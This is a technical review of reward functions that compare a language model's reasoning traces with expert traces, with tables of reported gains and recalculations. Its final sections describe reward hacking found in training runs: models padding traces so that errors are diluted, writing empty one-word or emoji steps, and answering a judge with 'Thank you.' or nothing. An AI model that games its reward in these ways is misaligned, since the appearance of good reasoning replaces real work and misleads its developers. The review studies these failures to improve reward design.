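The rule rewards a model for choosing what to work on next as the teacher did, but it gives no reward to a rollout that begins differently, even if every later step is excellent.

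Xu and colleagues add these points to the reward for a right answer, with equal weight. The rule as stated doesn't cap the total. A rollout that follows the teacher for six steps and gets only the last answer wrong would earn 5.5, while a correct rollout with a different first step would earn 1. Unless the program rescales the points, training would favour the wrong answer.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on R1's traces. Ordinary GRPO on the same 3,200 problems hardly changed its accuracy. Training with the step reward beat GRPO by 1.3 points on AIME 2024, 3.0 points on GPQA Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions) and 1.4 points on MATH500. They also trained a model that hadn't learned from R1, and its AIME score rose from 10.3 to 21.0. That experiment has no GRPO baseline on the same problems, so the reward for right answers may account for much of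 the improvement.

These rules can score the same trace differently, as the psychosis example shows. The next table uses the ground costs from the original worked example and adds a false remark whose ground cost to each expert step is 0.9. The transport column shows one minus the transport cost. The position column uses plain cosine similarity for the two expert steps, and the last column assumes that the only matches are M1 with E1 and M2 with E2.

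| Model's trace | Transport | Best match per expert step | Same position | Points until the first mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1, M2, M3 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 2 |
| M1, M1, M1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1 |
| M2, M1, M3 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0 |
| False remark, M1, M2, M3 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 |

All four rules give the trace that repeats the copper step a lower score than the original trace. The third trace considers the drug before the copper. A doctor can reason in that order, so this trace is as good as the first, but the two ordered rules give it very low scores. The false remark lowers every score except the best match. It lowers the ordered scores only because it pushes the good steps out of position, and a true remark in the same place would lower them just as much.

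Transport gives the most reasonable scores in this example, although it scores the trace with the false remark only slightly higher than the one that never mentions the drug. The ordered rules might do better in a proof, where order matters more.

### Comparing the kinds of steps

Two solutions can use different mathematics and still have a similar outline, such as choosing a strategy, applying a formula, simplifying and checking. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) introduces TACReward, which rewards a model for following the outline of a trace by DeepSeek R1. A language model labels each step in both traces with one of 20 activities, such as "apply theorem" or "verify with example". Process-mining software, which companies use to check whether staff follow a procedure, then compares the two series of labels.

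The program lines up the labels in order and charges 1 for each reference step that the model leaves out and 1 for each step that it adds. Its score for fitness is

$$\text{fitness} = 1 - \frac{\text{cost of the best alignment}}{\text{cost if nothing matched}}$$

Suppose both traces have five steps and the model swaps two neighbouring ones. The best alignment leaves out one step and adds it back in the other position, which counts as two mismatches. The maximum is 10, so fitness is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. The program also reconstructs a general procedure from the model's trace and calculates its precision, which is lower if the procedure allows many steps that the reference doesn't contain. The reward is the harmonic mean of fitness and precision, which is low if either is low.

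The reward does not depend on the content of the steps. If a model applies the wrong formula, simplifies it incorrectly and checks the result carelessly, its steps can still have the same labels as R1's, and it would then receive the full reasoning reward. Only the separate reward for a right answer can penalise these errors.

Lee and colleagues added the reward to four training methods and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for 240 steps with each. PPO is an older method that scores one rollout at a time, RLOO and GSPO are relatives of GRPO, and the scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

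| Method | Right answers only | With TACReward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 22.3 | 20.8 |
| RLOO | 20.4 | 21.6 |
| GRPO | 19.9 | 22.5 |
| GSPO | 17.2 | 30.7 |

The paper gives 32.5 for the last figure, but that is an average over seven benchmarks, while the 17.2 beside it is an average over five. On the same five, the gain is 13.5 points instead of 15.3. More than half of that gain comes from one test, the mathematics section of the Korean university entrance exam, where the score rose from 16.7 to 53.3. GSPO without the new reward also did worse than the untrained model, which averaged 19.4. The 2.5-point gain with GRPO is probably a better estimate of the reward's effect.

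In another test, Lee and colleagues replaced R1 with weaker teachers. With a teacher that solved 68% of the training problems instead of 94%, the trained model's score on MATH500 fell from 49.8 to 44.2, and its other scores changed by less than 7 points. They conclude that the outline of the teacher's reasoning matters more than whether its answer is right. The evidence for this is weak. The same 1.5-billion-parameter model scores 69.4 on MATH500 before training in the paper's main comparison, so something else in these runs must have lowered its scores.

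They also tried each half of the reward alone. A model trained only on fitness wrote longer traces, and a model trained only on precision wrote shorter ones. Both did worse than a model trained on the two together. Ordinary transport has a similar balance, because its constraints penalise both missing and extra steps. The joint reward of Tziakouri and Menolascina penalises only missing steps, so it might also lead to longer traces.

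### Comparing gradients

Zheng and colleagues compare traces by what the model would learn from them. The worked solutions in NuminaMath-CoT, a large dataset of mathematics problems, serve as the expert references. If two solutions reason in the same way, training on either should change the model in a similar direction. A full comparison would involve billions of numbers for each trace, so Gradient-Aligned Reward uses a short substitute:

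1. Run the trace through the model and record the last hidden state at each token.
2. Calculate the gradient for each hidden state, which is how much the error in predicting the next token would change if each entry changed slightly.
3. Multiply each entry of the hidden state by the matching entry of the gradient.
4. Average these products over all the tokens, and scale the result to length one.

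The alignment *b* between a rollout and the worked solution is the cosine similarity of their two results. A wrong answer gets no reward, and a right answer gets

$$1 + 0.5\,\max(0,\; b - \bar b)$$

where *b̄* is the average alignment of the right answers in the group. (A small penalty for bad formatting can apply to both.)

Zheng and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with this reward and averaged every result over ten training runs, which makes theirs the most careful of these experiments. These are the success rates in per cent for the 8-billion-parameter model:

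| Benchmark | GRPO, one attempt | With gradients, one attempt | GRPO, 16 attempts | With gradients, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-AnswerBench | 6.99 | 8.14 | 31.05 | 33.73 |
| HMMT 2026 | 4.24 | 5.15 | 15.46 | 17.73 |
| HMMT 2025 | 4.50 | 6.00 | 18.00 | 19.83 |
| AIME 2026 | 8.00 | 9.17 | 33.83 | 36.49 |

The relative gains look large because the base rates are low, but the absolute gains on a single attempt are about 1 point. The smaller model also improved by 2.6 points on GPQA Diamond, although all its training problems were in mathematics. The extra calculations added 8.3% to the training time.

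In the last two columns, the success rate over 16 attempts rose on every benchmark. Pushing every rollout towards one trace could have lowered this rate by leaving the model with fewer ways to solve hard problems. Xu and colleagues likewise found that their model's reasoning became more varied during training and that the model solved slightly more problems when it had many attempts. However, any narrowing may take longer to appear. Over Zheng and colleagues' 400 training steps, the alignment of correct rollouts rose from an average of 0.10 to 0.42 and varied less from one rollout to another.

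The bonus can make some correct solutions less likely, even though Zheng and colleagues prove that it never lowers the reward for a right answer. This is because GRPO trains on the advantage, which depends on how a rollout's reward compares with the others in its group. Suppose all three rollouts in a group are right. One uses the expert's method and has an alignment of 0.45, and the other two use different methods and have alignments of 0.13. Their rewards are about 1.11, 1 and 1, so their advantages are +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. The negative advantages make the last two solutions less likely. Without the bonus, all three advantages would be zero.

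They also removed the reward for right answers and trained on alignment alone, and the model did much worse than with ordinary GRPO. Rewarding only resemblance to expert reasoning may therefore work poorly in fields with no checkable answers, where it might be the only reward available. But a measure based on gradients may fail there for reasons that don't apply to optimal transport.

### Training a judge on expert traces

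Fanconi and colleagues propose the remaining alternative to a fixed formula, a trained judge. It estimates the probability *D* that a trace belongs with the good examples, which include the model's own traces when their answers match the expert's. The reward is log *D* − log(1 − *D*), which is zero when *D* is 0.5. Training alternates between the judge and the model. A solution by another method can score as well as the expert's because the judge doesn't measure the distance to a particular expert trace.

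The experiments used three sources of expert traces. People wrote the solutions for the school-level problems in GSM8K. Language models wrote the traces for MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, and for MedReason, where doctors checked them. The table compares fine-tuning on these traces with training on a single score from the judge at the end of each rollout:

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | MedReason |
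|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 → 85.8 | 48.1 → 48.5 | 65.4 → 67.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 → 80.6 | 47.2 → 43.3 | 79.5 → 77.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.6 → 90.4 | 53.9 → 55.6 | 67.4 → 68.9 |

The judge did better than fine-tuning in seven of the nine cases, and by a wide margin on GSM8K. But fine-tuning can make a model worse, so these gains aren't comparable with gains over GRPO. It is also unclear how much the judge learned about reasoning. During training, the model's trace counts as good if its answer matches the expert's and bad otherwise. The answer is visible by the end of a trace, so a judge that scores only the last token may mostly have learned to recognise right answers.

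Judging every token made training unstable, although it should encourage more attention to the reasoning. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, accuracy was 38.4%, less than half the accuracy with the single score. Fanconi and colleagues think the judge's mistakes about individual tokens add up to a noisy reward. A developer who uses a transport plan to reward individual steps could have similar trouble.

Scores for each token were still useful for finding mistakes. When Fanconi and colleagues planted one error in a correct solution, the largest drop in the Llama judge's score came within seven tokens of the error 81% of the time, compared with about 33% by chance. Selecting the finished answer with the highest judge score from 16 attempts, instead of a random one, also raised accuracy in 26 of 27 settings. A transport reward couldn't do this for a new problem, because it needs an expert's trace to compare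 with.

### Leaving the private reasoning out

A model's output often has two parts, a long private chain of thought and a shorter solution for the reader. Deng and colleagues, whose text-matching reward gained about 3 points over an outcome reward, score only the step the model commits to. Pappone and colleagues likewise compare only the explanation meant for the student, though they also check that the model thought first.

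Expert references are usually finished solutions, so comparing them with the model's finished solution should leave fewer steps without a counterpart, and the developer has less need to loosen the transport constraints. But the model may reach its answer in some other way and then write a solution that resembles the expert's, and the reward would not detect this.

### Matching a trace or matching the facts

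*Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (Kansal and Jha, 2026) compares two kinds of reference. Its questions come from a medical knowledge graph, a network of facts such as which disease causes which symptom, and answering one requires following a path of up to five facts. Each question comes with its correct path and a reasoning trace by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, so a developer can reward resemblance to either.

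For the trace, they used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words the two texts share divided by the number of words that appear in at least one of them. For the path, they used coverage:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{words from the path that appear in the model's trace}}{\text{words in the path}}$$

Only the names of things on the path, such as diseases and drugs, count. The reward adds a small bonus for mentioning at least two of them and reduces the total if the model repeats itself.

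An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did best when rewarded for both covering the path and answering correctly. Rewarding similarity to Gemini's trace worked less well, and Kansal and Jha think it taught the model to imitate the trace's style instead of its logic.

This may be right, but the test changes both the reference and the formula. Unlike coverage, Jaccard similarity penalises every word that isn't in the reference. Suppose the model and Gemini each use 100 distinct words and share 30 of them. The Jaccard similarity is 30/170, or 0.18, even if those 30 include every important term, which would make coverage of the path 1. Part of the difference may therefore come from the formula. Measuring how much of Gemini's trace the model covers would have separated the effects of the two changes.

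Coverage also doesn't measure how the facts relate to each other. A trace in which a drug causes a disease gets the same reward as one in which the drug treats it, if both name the drug and the disease.

Kansal and Jha then used the path reward on a 14-billion-parameter model, after fine-tuning it on most of their questions. It answered 83.6% of the test questions correctly, while a model that was only fine-tuned answered 76.0% correctly. The advantage grew to 11.1 points on questions that needed five facts, although no training question needed more than three. Some of this gain may come from the reward for right answers, since the comparison is with fine-tuning alone.

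The result suggests shortening the expert's trace to its essential claims before computing a transport reward. Tziakouri and Menolascina shortened the specialists' justifications in this way. Doing so would remove much of the expert's style from the comparison and leave only the steps that matter.

### The comparison with transport that is missing

The table gives each method's gain over the fairest available baseline. The methods can't be ranked by these gains, because the models, problems and measures of success all differ.

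| What the reward compares | Who wrote the reference | Gain in points | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole explanations, by meaning | Tutors | 0.1 over shared words | Which point is missing |
| Best match for each expert claim | Specialists, condensed by a model | 6.0 over right answers only | Extra or false sentences |
| Chart steps in the same position | Reference derivations in the training data | 0.7 to 13.8 over the other rewards | A good step in a different position |
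| Plans, sub-problems and answers in order | DeepSeek R1 | 1.3 to 3.0 over GRPO | Anything after the first different plan |
| Kinds of steps | DeepSeek R1 | 2.5 over GRPO | Whether a step is correct |
| Gradients | Worked solutions in the dataset | 0.9 to 1.5 over GRPO | The merit of a different method |
| Trained judge's score | People or language models | −3.9 to 15.7 over fine-tuning | Bad reasoning behind a matching answer |
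| Text of the next step | DeepSeek R1 | 3.1 over right answers only | A correct step in other words |
| Names on a path of facts | Medical knowledge graph | 7.7 over fine-tuning | How the facts are connected |

The most useful missing experiment would repeat Tziakouri and Menolascina's training with a transport reward. The data, embeddings and correctness gate could stay the same, while the reward formula would change from the best match for each expert claim to the full transport cost. The two formulas differ only in whether all the model's own sentences have to be matched, so the result would show whether penalising extra material helps. A third run with one cosine similarity for the whole text would show whether splitting the reasoning into sentences is worth the extra work.

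The difference between best match and transport could be small. In Dong and colleagues' robot experiments, the rewards that required the learner to cover the whole demonstration did far better than the one that didn't, and differed much less from each other. Best match and transport both require coverage. Transport would have the clearest advantage if the model learned to pad its answers, because each unnecessary sentence would lower the reward.

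## Does closeness to an expert show that reasoning is good?

The rewards in the last section all treat resemblance to an expert as a sign of good reasoning. Whether it is one depends partly on what "good" means. A reader might mean any of these:

- **Soundness:** every step is correct.
- **Accuracy:** the steps lead to the right answer.
- **Faithfulness:** the trace reflects what actually produced the model's answer.

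A trace can have one of these qualities without the others. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) counts a solution as correct only if every step is correct, so one error makes the whole trace unsound. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) lists ways unsound solutions still reach the right answer, such as two miscalculated numbers that happen to add up to the correct total. A model can also pick an answer first and then write a correct derivation of it, which would be sound and accurate but not faithful.

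### The argument from closeness to soundness

Closeness to an expert's trace would be a reliable sign of soundness if four things were true:

1. The expert's trace is sound.
2. Sound traces for the same problem resemble one another.
3. Unsound traces don't resemble sound ones.
4. The embeddings register the difference.

The soundness of the expert's trace is the easiest condition to ensure, because a developer can check the references once, before training starts. Soundness is a fair assumption for a specialist's published case report, but a less safe one when the expert is a stronger model, since Yeadon and colleagues found reasoning errors even in frontier models' correct solutions.

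Even ordinary mathematics raises problems for the next two premises. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) describes a model calculating a determinant, a number computed from a square table of numbers. The model broke the calculation into terms, one of which should have been −4 × 30 = −120. It wrote +120 for that term and got 323 instead of 83.

Suppose an expert solves this problem in five steps, and one rollout copies them with that single sign flipped. Only two of its steps differ from the expert's, the bad term and the total. Another rollout simplifies the table by row reduction and gets 83, so only its last step matches the expert's. With invented ground costs, the comparison might look like this:

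| Rollout | Steps that match exactly | Ground cost of each other step | Transport cost | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy with one sign flipped | 3 of 5 | 0.04 | 0.016 | 323 |
| Row reduction | 1 of 5 | 0.50 | 0.400 | 83 |

The wrong solution is 25 times closer to the expert's than the right one is. The ground cost of 0.50 isn't too high for row reduction, because even the matched steps in Tan and colleagues' real traces were slightly further apart on average.

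Even with better embeddings, an unsound trace could rank closer to the expert's than a sound one, because a trace is sound only if every step is correct, while transport cost is a weighted average over steps. Suppose an ideal embedding gives a false step a ground cost of 1. A thirty-step copy of the expert's trace with one false step would then have a transport cost of about 0.03, since that step carries a thirtieth of the weight. A sound trace that rewords every step, at a ground cost of 0.1 each, would have a transport cost of 0.10 and rank further from the expert's.

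### The same mathematics in different words

Measurements confirm that two sound statements of the same mathematics can have very different embeddings. *Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B?* (Ye, Rao and colleagues, 2026) collected 270 pairs of statements that mean the same thing in the vocabularies of two different fields. For example, set theory defines the identity map by what it does to each element, while category theory defines it by how it combines with other maps. The paper embedded all 540 statements and checked whether each one's nearest neighbour was its partner.

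The best existing embedding model ranked the partner first only 25% of the time, though this is still far better than picking one of the other 539 statements at random. The partner was among the nearest ten 77% of the time. So the embeddings carry some information about equivalence, but vocabulary often has more influence, and statements mostly clustered by field instead of by meaning. *MathNet* (2026) found a similar pattern in another test of mathematical retrieval, where the strongest models ranked the right match first only about 5% of the time but often had it in the first ten.

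These tests are easier than the case of the alternative proof, because equivalent statements have the same meaning, while two proofs that take different routes may share only the theorem they prove.

A developer could train an embedding model to pay more attention to the mathematics. Ye and colleagues did this with formal and informal versions of the same theorems. One model's success rate rose from 17.0% to 27.2%, but the model got worse at two other tasks, including finding duplicate questions on a mathematics forum. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) reports a similar trade-off from training on negation and swapped roles.

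### Negation, swapped roles and changed numbers

The flipped sign is one of many small edits that reverse a meaning. Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, tested 29 embedding models on such edits. They started with pairs of paraphrases, such as "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent" and "The snake bites the tiger". A program turned a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changed one thing in the graph, and turned it back into a sentence, such as "The tiger bites the snake". They then counted how often the altered sentence was at least as close to the original as the true paraphrase was:

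| Change | Altered sentence at least as close (%) |
|---|---|
| Replace a word with its opposite | 31 |
| Negate the sentence | 29 |
| Swap two roles | 21 |
| Remove a detail | 10 |
| Replace a word with a more general one | 9 |

The embedding models do detect negation most of the time, since an embedding that went only by shared words would do much worse than this. But the paraphrase stands for a language model that makes the expert's point in its own words, and the altered sentence stands for one that copies the expert and gets the point backwards. A reward that is higher for the second in three cases out of ten is a poor guide to the quality of a single step. The embedding models also did worse when the paraphrases shared fewer words with the original, as is normal when a language model and an expert write independently. Most of these embedding models are small and some are old. The best,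 sentence-t5-large, did much better than the average.

Cosine similarity is more likely to miss a one-word change in meaning when a step is long, because the word is a smaller part of the text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) tests a long sentence about funding for a university programme. Negating the sentence left it closer to the original (a cosine similarity of 0.98) than changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" did (0.96).

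In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026), Frias tested a working software check that approves a rewritten instruction if its embedding is close enough to the original's. The check approved all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One of them turned "Withhold the study drug" into "Administer the study drug", with a cosine similarity of 0.96, which would be a ground cost of 0.04. In a separately written set of instructions, a faithful rewrite scored closer to the original than a negated one 44% of the time, and closer than one with a changed quantity only 7% of the time.

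Frias traces these failures to the way people write. Reversing a sentence's meaning takes a word or two, while agreeing with it in fresh words replaces nearly all of them, so the reversal shares more words with the original. When Frias compared reversals in the original's wording with agreements in new wording, all nine embedding set-ups ranked the reversal closer to the original at least 96% of the time. When both shared equally many words with the original, the two best models ranked the agreement closer 79–90% of the time. Frias used only ten pairs of each kind, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the contrast is too large to be chance.

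Embeddings seem to be weakest at representing numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, here 20% and 5%. On average, the right answer was closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test is stricter than a transport cost requires, because the ground cost only has to distinguish 323 from 83, not identify the larger number. Still, changing a blood pressure from 120/80 to 180/110 barely changes the wording of a medical reasoning step but greatly changes its meaning.

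### Do automatic scores agree with judges?

Tests on single sentences may underestimate how well embeddings work on whole solutions, in which many steps can differ at once. *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer, 2026) used a more realistic sample of 992 solutions from a thermodynamics exam at ETH Zurich. A language model transcribed the handwriting into five text formats without correcting anything. Solutions with similar embeddings tended to receive similar marks from human graders, but the relationship was modest with all nine embedding methods and all five formats.

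The test probably understates what a comparison with an expert could achieve. Two students can each get half marks for solving different halves of a problem, so equal marks don't imply similar reasoning. Comparing each student's solution with a full-mark solution would avoid this problem. Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer also gave each solution a single embedding, which hides the individual steps.

*Chasing Consistency* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares traces with human-written references. For every pair of steps in a trace, its Alignment Score measures how uncertain a language model is about whether one step implies or contradicts the other, then compares the resulting pattern with the reference's. Like the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, the score compares the relations inside two traces, not the statements themselves.

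The reported correlations between the Alignment Score and four standard benchmarks, across seven language models, range from 0.64 to 0.86. Recalculating them from the published scores gives 0.44 instead of 0.86 for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and 0.73 instead of 0.80 for GSM8K. Seven models are also too few for a precise estimate. The individual scores are more informative. GPT-Neo, which solves 1.3% of GSM8K, has an Alignment Score of 71.6, and GPT-4, which solves 94.8%, has 74.8. With references one step long, GPT-4 scored 50.4 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B scored 57.9.

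Reasoning can also be scored without comparing it to an expert's. In *TRACE*, Kim and Yang (2026) trained a small model to label each sentence of a trace by its role in the argument. The categories, such as claim, evidence and warrant (the reason the evidence supports the claim), come mostly from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. A trace scores well if its sentences have clear roles and follow each other sensibly, for example when evidence leads to a claim. It loses points when one expression of doubt follows another.

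Kim and Yang ran seven language models on 39 benchmarks, giving 273 model-benchmark pairs. Across these pairs, the average TRACE score correlated with accuracy at 0.74. That is a strong result for a score computed without checking whether anything is true, but it compares averages. Models probably produce both tidier reasoning and more right answers on easy benchmarks, so the correlation doesn't show that TRACE can pick the better of two traces for the same problem.

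Another of their experiments comes closer to that. DeepSeek-R1 and another model answered the same requests, GPT-4.1 chose the better answer, and Kim and Yang checked how often the higher score went to the same one:

| Score | Mathematics | Coding | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 64% | 56% | 50% |
| Variety of vocabulary | 59% | 53% | 53% |

Guessing would agree with the judge half the time, so TRACE is a weak measure of the quality of individual answers. In mathematics, it did only about six points better than a measure of how varied the words are. Yet adding TRACE to a reward for right answers and length raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.7%. A noisy score can still improve a model over thousands of rollouts, so poor agreement with a judge doesn't rule out a useful reward.

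Kim and Yang acknowledge that fluent reasoning from a false premise scores well on TRACE, and hesitant reasoning that reaches the right answer scores badly. A transport cost has an advantage because it compares the content of the reasoning with an expert's. It would detect a premise the expert never used, but it could easily miss one that reverses one of the expert's.

The trained judge that Zhang and colleagues used in their gated reward had the highest agreement with a larger model's preferences, matching them on 88.6% of pairs of correct traces. Two judges trained to score individual steps matched them on 46.3% and 62.5%. The comparison favours the first judge because it was trained on preferences from the same larger model. Those preferences were also partly about efficiency and organisation, which some readers may not count as good reasoning.

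None of these studies tested a transport cost against human ratings of reasoning. Chen and colleagues came closest in their measurements for SHEAR. They found that, among solutions at the same stage, distance from the opposing rollouts was only weakly related to success.

### Did the reasoning produce the answer?

Unlike soundness, faithfulness can't be judged from the text alone. Two models could write identical traces, with the same transport cost, even if one model's answer depended on the trace and the other's was fixed before the trace began.

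Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, test for this by interrupting the model. They cut the trace off after each token, force an answer, and record the probability *p*ₖ that the model gives to its eventual answer after *k* tokens. The causal importance of the reasoning is

$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

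where *T* is the length of the trace and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of the KL divergence that is never infinite. If a model gives its answer a probability of 0.95 from the first token to the last, the CIR is 0. If the probability is 0.05 for the first three quarters of the trace and 0.95 after that, the CIR is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms).

Their other measure, sufficiency, gives a separate model the trace with any explicit statement of the answer removed, once with the question and once without. Sufficiency is 1 if the model reaches the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient, since a trace can pass with some steps missing.

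Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with outcome rewards on 40 reasoning tasks. Training improved accuracy, but the causal importance of the reasoning fell on 19 tasks and its sufficiency fell on 17. On tasks where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning was about 5 points more accurate than the one that reasoned. On the other tasks, the model that reasoned was about 18 points more accurate. So on some tasks the reasoning trace contributed almost nothing to the answer, and scoring its resemblance to an expert's would not have shown how the model got its answers.

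Expert traces helped, though not as a reward. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both measures were near zero and collected traces from o3-mini, a stronger model. They fine-tuned the small model on the traces without the final answers, then trained it with outcome rewards as before. These are the approximate values at the end:

| Expert traces | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
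| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without expert traces to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. A model that learns how an expert works through a problem apparently comes to rely on that method. This is encouraging for a transport reward, which has a similar aim. But the small model learned by copying, and Yu and colleagues didn't measure whether traces closer to o3-mini's were more faithful. They also raised both measures without an expert by adding either one to the outcome reward, and accuracy stayed about the same. Developers can therefore reward faithful reasoning directly.

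### Ranking rollouts for the same problem

A defender of the transport reward can answer much of this. GRPO only compares rollouts for the same problem, so any distance from the expert that they all share cancels out. The developer can also collect several references, so that a proof by row reduction has a similar one to match, and reward only correct solutions, which excludes the copy with the flipped sign.

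The reply is a good one, but it covers some cases and not others:

| Case | Ranking within a group | Several references | Correctness gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rollouts differ from the expert equally in style | Solves it | No help | No help |
| One flipped sign, wrong answer | Little help | No help | Solves it |
| Two errors that cancel out, right answer | Little help | No help | No help |
| Valid proof by another route | No help | Solves it if a reference takes that route | No help |
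| Answer settled before the reasoning | No help | No help | No help |

Ranking also provides the best reason to discount some of the embedding results. Rollouts from one model tend to share its vocabulary, so they may overlap with the expert's wording to a similar degree. When the overlap was similar, the strongest models in Frias's test could usually distinguish agreement from reversal.

But a single error is easily lost among differences in wording. Suppose two rollouts have *n* steps each and are equally good except that one contains an error, which adds *δ* to the ground cost of that step. Wording makes each step's ground cost vary independently with a standard deviation of *s*. The error adds *δ*/*n* to the transport cost, while the difference between the two rollouts has a standard deviation of *s*√(2/*n*). If the variation is roughly normal, the sound rollout ranks closer with probability

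$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{s\sqrt{2n}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *δ* and *s* both equal to 0.1, this is 62% for five steps and 55% for thirty. An error that adds only 0.04, like the change from "withhold" to "administer", would bring the last figure down to 52%.

When the answer is checkable, the gate catches most errors that matter for accuracy. Without a gate, as in the analytical writing that Cai and colleagues describe, a reversed step has almost no effect on the reward. The transport plan does show which model step matches which expert step, so a program could check each matched pair for contradictions. In place of the software check, Frias tried a model trained to recognise contradictions. It separated faithful rewrites from altered ones 83% of the time on the first set of instructions, but only 53% on the set written separately. Frias suggests having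 a judge compare each pair instead, which might work better but would be much less simple than a fixed distance.

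## What can go wrong when a model is trained to be close?

A measure can rank ordinary traces well and still make a bad reward. Developers test a measure on traces the model already writes, but training makes the model write more of whatever scores highest. If a rare kind of trace scores well without being good, developers will probably not see it in their tests, and the model will probably learn to write it during training.

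Suppose one rollout in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the measure and gets a closeness score of 1.0. Ordinary rollouts score about 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and better ones always score higher than worse ones. A test on 20 traces has a 2% chance of including an exploit, so the measure will almost always look excellent. But with 64 rollouts per problem, about 6% of GRPO groups will include one. In those groups, the exploit's advantage is about +4.8, three times that of an ordinary rollout with a score of 0.8. Each update makes the exploit more common, so more groups include it next time.

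Choosing among candidate solutions can expose such flaws even without training. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) describes a system that used a trained judge to pick the best line of reasoning. One step required a number to be at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible. The judge scored this step 0.973, and the system gave a wrong answer.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage of training at which raising the proxy reward lowers the true one. It recounts an early experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), who used a fixed reward model in place of human judges to supply the true reward, and trained policies on an imperfect copy of that model. As a policy drifted from its starting point, the true reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence and then fell. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*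 (2026) describes similar declines in newer methods that train no separate reward model.

A score can correlate strongly with accuracy and still be gamed when used as a reward, as happened with TRACE, Kim and Yang's score for argument structure. In an appendix, they report that when TRACE was the only reward, the model cut its reasoning down to a single claim with minimal evidence and no expressions of doubt. When they added a reward for length, the model wrote well-structured reasoning that was factually irrelevant. Adding a reward for right answers mitigated both problems. These runs were preliminary, and Kim and Yang give no figures for them.

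### Diluting an error

The transport cost is an average, which gives a model an easy way to hide a mistake. Suppose the expert's trace has two steps. The model writes a good match for each, at a ground cost of 0.1, and one wrong step with a ground cost of 0.9 to both. Each model step has a third of the weight, so the transport cost is

$$\frac{0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9}{3} \approx 0.367$$

Now suppose the model writes each good step four times and leaves the error in place. The error has only a ninth of the weight, and the transport cost is

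$$\frac{8(0.1) + 0.9}{9} \approx 0.189$$

The padding doesn't improve the reasoning, but the padded trace now ranks ahead of an error-free trace with two good steps, each at a ground cost of 0.2. With *N* steps in total, the padded trace's cost is 0.1 + 0.8/*N*, so enough padding removes almost the whole penalty for the error.

The column constraint penalises a model that repeats only one of the good steps, but not one that repeats both equally, because the proportions stay right. If three rollouts in a group make the error in three steps and a fourth pads it out to nine steps, the padded rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each.

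This is an inference from the formula, but a similar reward failed in much the same way. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* trained a model to write critiques and rewarded their similarity to human critiques. The first version of the reward measured recall, the share of the human critiques' points that the model covered. The model learned to write far too many critiques, and its benchmark results got worse. The next version used F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's points that match a human one. Late in training, the similarity reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell, and the model kept repeating identical critiques.

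Repetition can raise F1 for the same reason that it lowers a transport cost. If people make two points and the model makes both plus a wrong one, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.80. If the model makes each good point four times and the wrong one once, and the judge counts every copy, precision rises to 8/9 and F1 to 0.94.

### When every step earns a reward

The problem is worse when a program adds up positive step scores, because the total has no upper limit. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model with a reward for right answers plus a judge's score for each step. The model learned to write many short steps with little or no content, such as "Understand pattern", and eventually steps of a single word or an emoji. One such solution received a total reward of 146. The model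 was less accurate than when trained with the reward for right answers alone. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists other reports of unnecessary steps, as well as reports of solutions with hardly any steps.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found that rewarding a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model with the sum of a judge's scores made training collapse at step 25. By step 80, the model's average over five mathematics benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. When the worst reasoning step determined the reward instead, the average rose to 49.3%. But the judge's reward still stopped tracking accuracy at training step 270, when the model had learned to write irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. The judge scored each reasoning step without access to later ones, so it gave a polite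 remark a high score even when no solution followed.

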